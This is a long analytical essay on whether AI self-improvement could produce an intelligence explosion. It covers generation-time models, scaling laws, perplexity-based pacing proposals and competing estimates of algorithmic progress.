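Ord admits that A log A falls in a very narrow range between exponential and singular growth. Even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could move an explosion out of that range. The range becomes much wider once the equation accounts for the time each round takes.

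### What changes when each round takes time

The discussion so far has left out the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. Someone has to find the improvement, train a model that uses it and put that model to work. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

If A_n is the capability after n rounds, the next round gives A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n), where f is the gain that a system of that capability can achieve. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 2, the next values are 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. With the same starting point, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity halfway through the first round. In the version with rounds, each round adds a finite amount. If every round takes at least three months, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so capability can't reach infinity in finite time, however steeply the gains rise.

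Doubling times can fall even when the generation time, the time each round takes, stays the same. If a laboratory multiplies its efficiency by 2, 4 and then 16 in successive three-month rounds, its average doubling time halves every round and heads towards zero.

Ord proves that when growth happens in rounds, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the rounds last 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, their total length is infinite, so no sequence of finite gains can make capability infinite by a finite date. Shortening the nth round slightly, from 1/n to 1/n^1.01 of a month, makes all the rounds fit into about a hundred months, and then even gains as small as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough to reach infinity.

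The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff anticipated Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the computers they are improving. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so computing speed reaches infinity at the end of year four.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) used a slower model in which growth depended on spending. The cost of computing halved every four years, and he expected it to halve every two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. If each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much capacity as the whole community of human computer scientists had, capacity became infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51, less than five times as long as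 with the full budget.

Solomonoff thought that the hardware would become affordable around 2025, at ten million dollars a year, in which case his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. He didn't believe that result, writing that infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and instead predicted at least hundredfold growth over those eleven years. The main weakness of his model is its assumption that the time per doubling consists entirely of thinking, since faster researchers don't make the construction of a chip factory proportionally faster.

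Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the continuous equation and confirm that any delay prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time. Growth is still alarmingly fast. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by a constant factor in each delay period, about 1.39 with their illustrative numbers. A laboratory that had already doubled capability ten times would double it roughly four more times in the next period, then five, then seven.

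Burtsev finds the same kind of speed limit. The loop can amplify an improvement by no more than a certain factor per development cycle, however much compute and staff a developer adds. If that factor is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. The developer can raise this limit only by strengthening the feedback or shortening the cycle.

### What stops the rounds from getting shorter

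Some loops are already very short. An agent can redesign its scaffold, the software wrapped around the model, in seconds. Finding a better way to pretrain a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Ord doubts that the fast loops alone could cause an intelligence explosion, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold but never changes the underlying model will probably soon run out of useful changes.

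Training is the most obvious slow step in a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a leading training run takes about three months. Runs can get shorter as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time.

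Using some efficiency gains to shorten training slows the acceleration only modestly. Forethought's central guess was that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to p = 1.2. Halving the length of training as well requires a sixth doubling, which lowers p to about 1.17 and makes the acceleration take roughly 20% longer. Retraining has a larger effect in extreme cases. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, the extra doubling lowers p from 2 to 1.5.

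These figures assume that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Forethought also considered cases where full automation arrived suddenly, while runs still took 100 days. In one such case, retraining raised the time to infinity from five months to 16, or to only ten if runs took 30 days. Forethought concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs became shorter first, or unless improvements that need no retraining, such as better use of tools and cheaper inference, turned out to be large. Ord's doubts about fast loops apply to this second exception, since such improvements could produce a rapid burst of progress but it isn't clear that they could sustain it.

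A developer can't keep using efficiency gains to shorten training runs forever, either. Cutting a run from 90 days to one takes between six and seven doublings of efficiency that the developer can't then use to improve capability, and cutting it from a day to a minute takes about ten more. Long before runs got that short, other delays would probably take up most of each round. Each training step needs the result of the last, so a developer can't split all the work among more chips. Someone or something also has to test the new model before it takes over the research. Ord expects every loop to have some minimum time, though nobody has established how long it is.

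### From human pace to machine pace

If there is such a minimum, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would probably go through several phases. It would start from the roughly exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would speed up from human towards machine pace, and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, the room for improvement would run out and AI capabilities would level off.

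The laboratory whose rounds shrank by a quarter each time, from twelve months to a minimum of one, would accelerate for nine rounds, or about 44 months. If it doubled its efficiency in every round, it would be 512 times as efficient by then. Over the next twelve months, growing at a constant rate, it would become another 4,096 times as efficient. Someone watching only for a rising growth rate would therefore think the explosion had ended just before the year with the largest gain.

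The phases depend on each round bringing the same percentage gain. If each round added a fixed amount, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear. The fast exponential phase might also never arrive if the software starts close to its ceiling, because improvement could run out while the rounds were still getting shorter.

### What measurements can and can't settle

Returns observed over a finite period can't establish whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens all the way to infinity. In Ord's two sequences of rounds, for example, the sequence that never reaches infinity has taken about 7.5 months after a thousand rounds, and the one that does has taken about 7.3. No real laboratory could measure its progress well enough to tell them apart.

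A rising growth rate isn't enough to show that growth is hyperbolic, which would make capability infinite at a finite date. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Hyperbolic growth could start this way, but so could growth whose monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, and in that case capability stays finite on every date.

Changing the scale affects the question less than one might fear. Taking logarithms can turn an exponential into a straight line but can't remove an infinity, although using a bounded scale can. Ord notes that METR's task length could in principle become infinite just because a model had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, and such a model might still be worse than people at other things.

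Telling accelerating growth from steady exponential growth is easier, but it still takes time. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and already knows the initial rate. With p = 1.39 and improvements of 10% each, their formula implies that the observer needs about 30 improvements to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error. By then, about two-thirds of the expected time to infinity has passed. If the improvements are only 1% each, the observer needs about 130 of them, but only about 40% of the time has passed. Outsiders are in a much worse position because they see only occasional model releases, not each improvement. Burtsev adds that a loop that has just begun to amplify itself can look like ordinary progress.

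Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also want to know how p has been changing, and how far and how fast developers can shorten the rounds. He suggests governments might require the leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Generation times, unlike intelligence, have an agreed unit, and the companies could start reporting them now.

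## What additional compute buys

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but developers can precisely measure how well a language model predicts text. Since 2020 they have also had formulas, called scaling laws, for how prediction improves as they add compute. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite these laws, because each further improvement requires several times as much compute as the last.

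### How prediction error falls

A model's loss is its average prediction error on text it wasn't trained on. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss is 0.69. If it gives nine-tenths, its loss is 0.11. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity by raising e to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

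Some of the loss is irreducible. Nobody can predict the name of a character who hasn't appeared in the story yet, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. More compute can lower only the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the best-known scaling law, which researchers call the Chinchilla formula after the team's model:

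L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Both follow a power law, so ten times the parameters always cuts the second term by 54%, and ten times the text always cuts the third by 48%.

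A developer with ten times the compute can't use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, because training takes about 6 × N × D operations. With the best split between parameters and text, both terms shrink at the same rate, and reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), where C is compute and 0.154 is (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28). Ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about 30%, and halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a total loss of 1.94, with only 0.25 of that reducible. Ten times the compute would bring the total down to about 1.86, and a hundred times to about 1.81.

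Researchers found the power law by measurement and haven't agreed on why it holds. A plausible explanation is that text contains a huge number of patterns, a few very common and most rare, and that models learn the common ones first. Suppose the kth most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.3. If a model has learned the n most common patterns, its error comes from the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to 1/n^0.3. Learning ten times as many patterns then halves the error, which is close to what the Chinchilla formula gives for ten times the parameters.

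If this is right, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt gains. *Loss in the Crowd* similarly hypothesizes that sudden breakthroughs happen throughout training but disappear in the average, and it introduces a method for finding them. The forum post *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities* notes that individual abilities can jump while overall loss follows its power law.

The Chinchilla formula corrected an earlier one, and later researchers have improved on it. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan found that the best model size grows with the 0.73 power of compute. Hoffmann's team put the power at 0.50. With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan would have built a model 5.4 times as large and trained it on only 1.9 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann would have used about 3.2 times as much of each. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling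 Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the discrepancy to Kaplan's decision to leave out the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up a large share of a small model. The formula in Li and Maddison's *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* also accounts for how much text the model processes between adjustments to its parameters. It predicted loss more accurately than Chinchilla's for training budgets up to a thousand times larger.

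Better algorithms also change the constants. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) discusses a version of the formula in which both reducible terms shrink by a fixed percentage every year, even if N and D stay the same. The paper criticizes this version for assuming that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year.

This shift has been so large that the compute used in a single training run is now a poor guide to the model's capability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure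 in one run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling laws for loss describe only pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a standard measure of progress. He thinks most other methods only harness the intelligence a model acquires in pretraining. Loss is also practical because it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

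Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own losses. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argues that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. To show this, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability that the institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. 凤凰网 reproduces the figures, including these:

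| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's losses aren't comparable with Anthropic's. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Loss still matters, since the best models from each company have much lower losses than their predecessors. The comparison shows how large the gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning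 were, but not how much compute they took, because the table doesn't include it.

Kaplan has other reasons for not basing a limit on loss. A company could make its loss look worse, for example by changing its training objective, and would lose almost nothing by doing so because customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur. Kaplan also expects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can magnify the effects of any flaw in how the training tasks reward a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's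 pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. Ivanov doesn't assume that the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

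Some of these gains may come from shifting a large share of compute to reinforcement learning, which a company can do only once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as over the previous two years. The speed-up began roughly when reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. The blog thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* noted that it occurred mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores began to rise twice as fast only in late 2025, perhaps because it scaled up reinforcement learning later. If so, each company's speed-up should end once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of its compute, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts.

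Developers can also use more compute when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. How much this helps depends on the problem. Suppose a computer can check the answers and the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With 22 attempts, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If its chance per attempt is 1%, it needs 230 attempts for the same 90% chance, and at 0.1% it needs about 2,300. If a benchmark's problems are spread evenly across these levels of difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of additional problems. The score then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until the solvable problems run out.

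This makes the cost of tokens important when comparing models. *How good is Mythos?* examines 2026 tests in which models carried out a simulated cyberattack, and finds that results varied considerably with the number of tokens each model could use. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview completed almost the same number of steps on average, but GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token. On the same dollar budget, GPT-5.5 could have reasoned for much longer.

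A laboratory pays for pretraining once and every copy of the model benefits, but it pays for longer reasoning each time a copy uses it. Chan and colleagues estimate an AI workforce of 20 million for OpenAI. If each AI researcher needed ten times as many tokens to do good work, that workforce would shrink to 2 million.

### Are the gains small?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), the information systems researcher Mohamed El Louadi uses the scaling laws as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argues that performance follows smooth power laws across more than six orders of magnitude, with no inflection point that would suggest self-accelerating improvement. He adds that progress is getting more expensive. By his figures, annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge,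 fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

MMLU scores are weak evidence because the test has a ceiling. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. That 3.8-point gain covers more than half the distance between GPT-4's score and the ceiling.

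Costs do rise, as the Chinchilla formula also implies, but it is harder to say how much a small fall in loss is worth. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. A fall of less than a quarter therefore accompanied a very large change in what the models could do. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

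Small improvements can matter so much partly because long tasks require many correct steps in a row. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles the length of the task it has an even chance of finishing, to 138 steps.

This effect can explain only a small part of recent progress, though. By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the length of tasks would take about 90 times the compute if mistakes fell in proportion to reducible loss. The 180-fold increase in task length that Anthropic reports for its models over two years would have required hundreds of trillions of times as much compute. Most of the increase must therefore have other causes, such as reinforcement learning, better algorithms and better tools.

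It is also hard to say how small a fall in loss is when nobody knows the irreducible part. Pachocki himself names the unknown floor as a problem with his proposal. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. If the floor is 0.4, OpenAI removed 28% of the reducible loss, which would take about nine times the effective compute with Chinchilla's exponents. If the floor is 0.7, it removed 70%, which would take about 2,600 times. (Those exponents come from other models and other text, so this is only an illustration.)

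A different problem with El Louadi's argument from smoothness is that scaling laws relate loss to compute, not to time. Loss could follow the same power law throughout an intelligence explosion while effective compute grew faster and faster. Researchers need measurements over time to tell whether progress is accelerating. El Louadi does plot loss against time, but he calculated the curve by applying Kaplan's 2020 law to the growth in training compute, so it leaves out any contribution from better algorithms.

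*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's data, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

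The acceleration could be a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but the forum user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research all at once. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. One of his concerns is that newer models train more heavily on code, which OpenAI uses for the test. Ivanov's results count somewhat against this concern, since in his 19 models it made little difference whether he measured perplexity on code or on other text.

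ECI scores haven't accelerated nearly as much as loss. METR researchers suggest this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with a better pretrained base might therefore gain less from long reasoning than expected from its loss. If this is right, the loss record overstates the recent acceleration, at least for the tasks in the index.

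### Which scale matters for the loop

For a given quality of software, ECI scores rise almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* statistically separates the gains from compute and software, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Sceptics can describe the straight line as diminishing returns, since each additional point requires multiplying compute by the same factor, while optimists can answer that each point might be worth more than the last.

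Both descriptions fit the chess record, because steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The same is true of general AI capability. METR's Thomas Kwa writes that no single axis is correct. The length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially, while Epoch AI built the ECI so that a constant rate of progress appears as a straight line. Benchmark scores can rank models, but measuring how many times better one is than another requires choosing a unit.

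For an intelligence explosion, the natural measure of capability is how much AI research a model can get done. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from AI engineers' reports that each extra point on the ECI has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by 15%.

These percentage gains compound. Suppose ten times the compute adds ten ECI points. At 9% per point, research becomes 2.4 times as productive, and at 15% about four times. If the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, research productivity therefore follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.37 in the first case and 0.61 in the second. Returns to compute still diminish, because ten times the compute makes research less than ten times as productive, but they diminish much less than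 the logarithmic curve suggests.

The 9% estimate is very uncertain. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later, a rise of 14%. Epoch AI lists the leading public model at 155.1 points in December 2025 and 158.6 in March 2026, so the gain is only about 4% per point. But both speed-ups are rough guesses, engineers may have been using stronger models than the public had, and part of the gain came from people learning to use the tools. Counting code output doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

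Additional compute can also provide more AI researchers instead of better ones. The number of copies of a model that a laboratory can run grows in proportion to its inference compute. This is why many economic models of the self-improvement loop measure progress by the amount of AI labour a laboratory can run on its chips. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent when that was a better use of their time.

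## How much better software has helped, and why

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can get more AI researchers, or better ones, only by improving its software. How far such improvement could go depends on how fast software has been improving, and on whether it would have improved as fast without ever larger training runs.

### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how capability depends on training compute, calculate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technological progress, as the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

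Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a capability score, and a company's new model uses ten times the compute of last year's model and scores 15 points higher. Compute accounts for 10 of those points and better software for the other 5. Adding 5 points through compute alone would take 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much, so software has become about 3.2 times as efficient. If the new model actually used twenty times the compute, compute accounts for about 13 points and software for only about 2, which is a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency. Underestimating the increase in compute by half therefore doubles the estimated gain from software.

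An error in the slope can distort the estimate more. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, software accounts for 10 points, and the estimated gain from software becomes a hundredfold.

Both errors are hard to avoid because outsiders have had only rough estimates of most leading models' training compute since 2024 and often have to compare just a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would imply that software becomes 5^12, or 244 million, times as efficient in a year.

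The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), uses far more data. The team collected the prediction errors of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted the Chinchilla formula to them, allowing for steady yearly improvement. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though the team never observed a gain that large between actual models.

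In reality, some developers have better software than others, and Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* argues that this can distort the slope, because developers decide how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A company with excellent algorithms might beat its rivals with less data, which makes data look less useful than it is. Ho's team estimated an exponent for data of about 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give about 0.37. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the growth rate could be overstated ninefold, in which case an apparent tripling each year would really be a gain of about 13%. But the exponents may differ for other reasons, and the bias can also make progress look slower than it is. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending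 on whether the developers with better algorithms used more data or less.

### Competing estimates

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured how the length of tasks a model can complete rises with compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The developer of each family trained models of several sizes by nearly the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. Task length rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. From the slope of that line, they estimate that software efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. This method reduces the selection problem, but two families are a small sample.

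Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now thinks the rate is higher. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, but admits that this guess could easily change from day to day. One of the firmer comparisons in the essay implies a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU.

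In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual innovations instead of inferring progress from a trend. They found that progress was much slower at small scale than at the frontier.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with later data) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
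| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 | Mostly pretraining, from task lengths |
| Epoch AI, from the ECI | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 frontier | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 | Selected pretraining innovations |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | about 1.3-fold | not estimated | The same innovations |

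These figures cover different things, so they needn't agree. The gap still matters a great deal, because a threefold gain each year compounds to 243-fold over five years, and a tenfold gain compounds to 100,000-fold.

### Why a few innovations account for most of the gain

GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have increased nearly a millionfold in that time. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which don't look very different.

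Nearly all of today's language models use the Transformer design, which researchers at Google published in 2017. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They varied the non-linear step inside each layer, the way the network represents word order, the rescaling that keeps its internal values stable, the rule for adjusting the parameters, and the schedule for the size of those adjustments. The rescaling and the adjustment rule helped most, but each gave less than a twofold gain, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference.

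The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement at this scale, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

The team found much larger gains when it compared the designs at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. In the fitted curves, reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is compute. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer is equivalent to a 352-fold increase in compute.

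The other large gain came from switching from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and text to Hoffmann's. The two recipes give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but Hoffmann's saves more compute as training runs grow. The Gundlach team's formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at the 2023 level and more than 40-fold at 10^25.

Everything else they counted multiplied the gain by 2.6 at the 2023 level, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought in ten years.

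Scale may matter even more than this, because the total includes a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that puts this gain at 7-fold at 10^22 operations and another that puts it at 20-fold at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

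The main weakness of the Gundlach study is how far it extrapolates. Its largest models had 29 million parameters, and extending the curves to the 2023 frontier means multiplying the compute by more than ten thousand. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the curves fixed to the measurements at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTM. The total is very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it in every version the team tried.

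### What a fixed stock of chips would take away

As the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out, the usual method would show software improving every year even if developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. This is because the Transformer's lead over older designs would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger modern Transformers rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

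If training compute stopped growing, this part of measured software progress would stop too, however many AI researchers worked on it. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing training runs, and would have doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at the slower rate comes from a single change, the switch to the Transformer. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still enlarge its training runs by moving compute from experiments, but it would soon have none left to move.

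Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is now capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 achieves nothing until the laboratory has more compute. In such a world, an automated laboratory could invent brilliant algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

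But the same authors suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to grow. If compute were fixed, they might look for improvements that work at that level and find more of them. Forethought adds that each increase in compute could make a new set of algorithms worthwhile, and today's training runs are far larger than any in the Gundlach experiments. An explosion that began at this scale might therefore have many unexplored improvements to draw on. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is supported by a measurement of how many such improvements exist.

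Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With full automation and fixed chips, progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that software progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion. But many estimates of r assume that efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold instead, those estimates roughly double, because a tenfold gain contains about twice as many doublings as a threefold one. The two corrections roughly cancel, though both are guesses. Ho, who discusses both in the Epoch AI essay, concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought but still possible.

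### How much of the progress is better data

The Gundlach experiments used the same training text throughout, so they can't show how much better text contributed. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge says he thinks it contributed a large share. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test questions aimed at the skills that developers measure.

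Millidge offered little detailed evidence but proposed getting some by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations per run. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times.

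The newest recipe with the newest data was about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe with 2019 data, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains from recipe and data would give 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the two sources as mostly independent because adding their separate effects predicts most of the variation in benchmark scores, but the gains overlap considerably when measured in compute.

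The result may not carry over to leading models. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a lot, whereas a large model may learn more from a bigger, messier dataset. Patel and Han also point out that model research probably helped most by making very large training runs possible, which a small-scale comparison can't measure.

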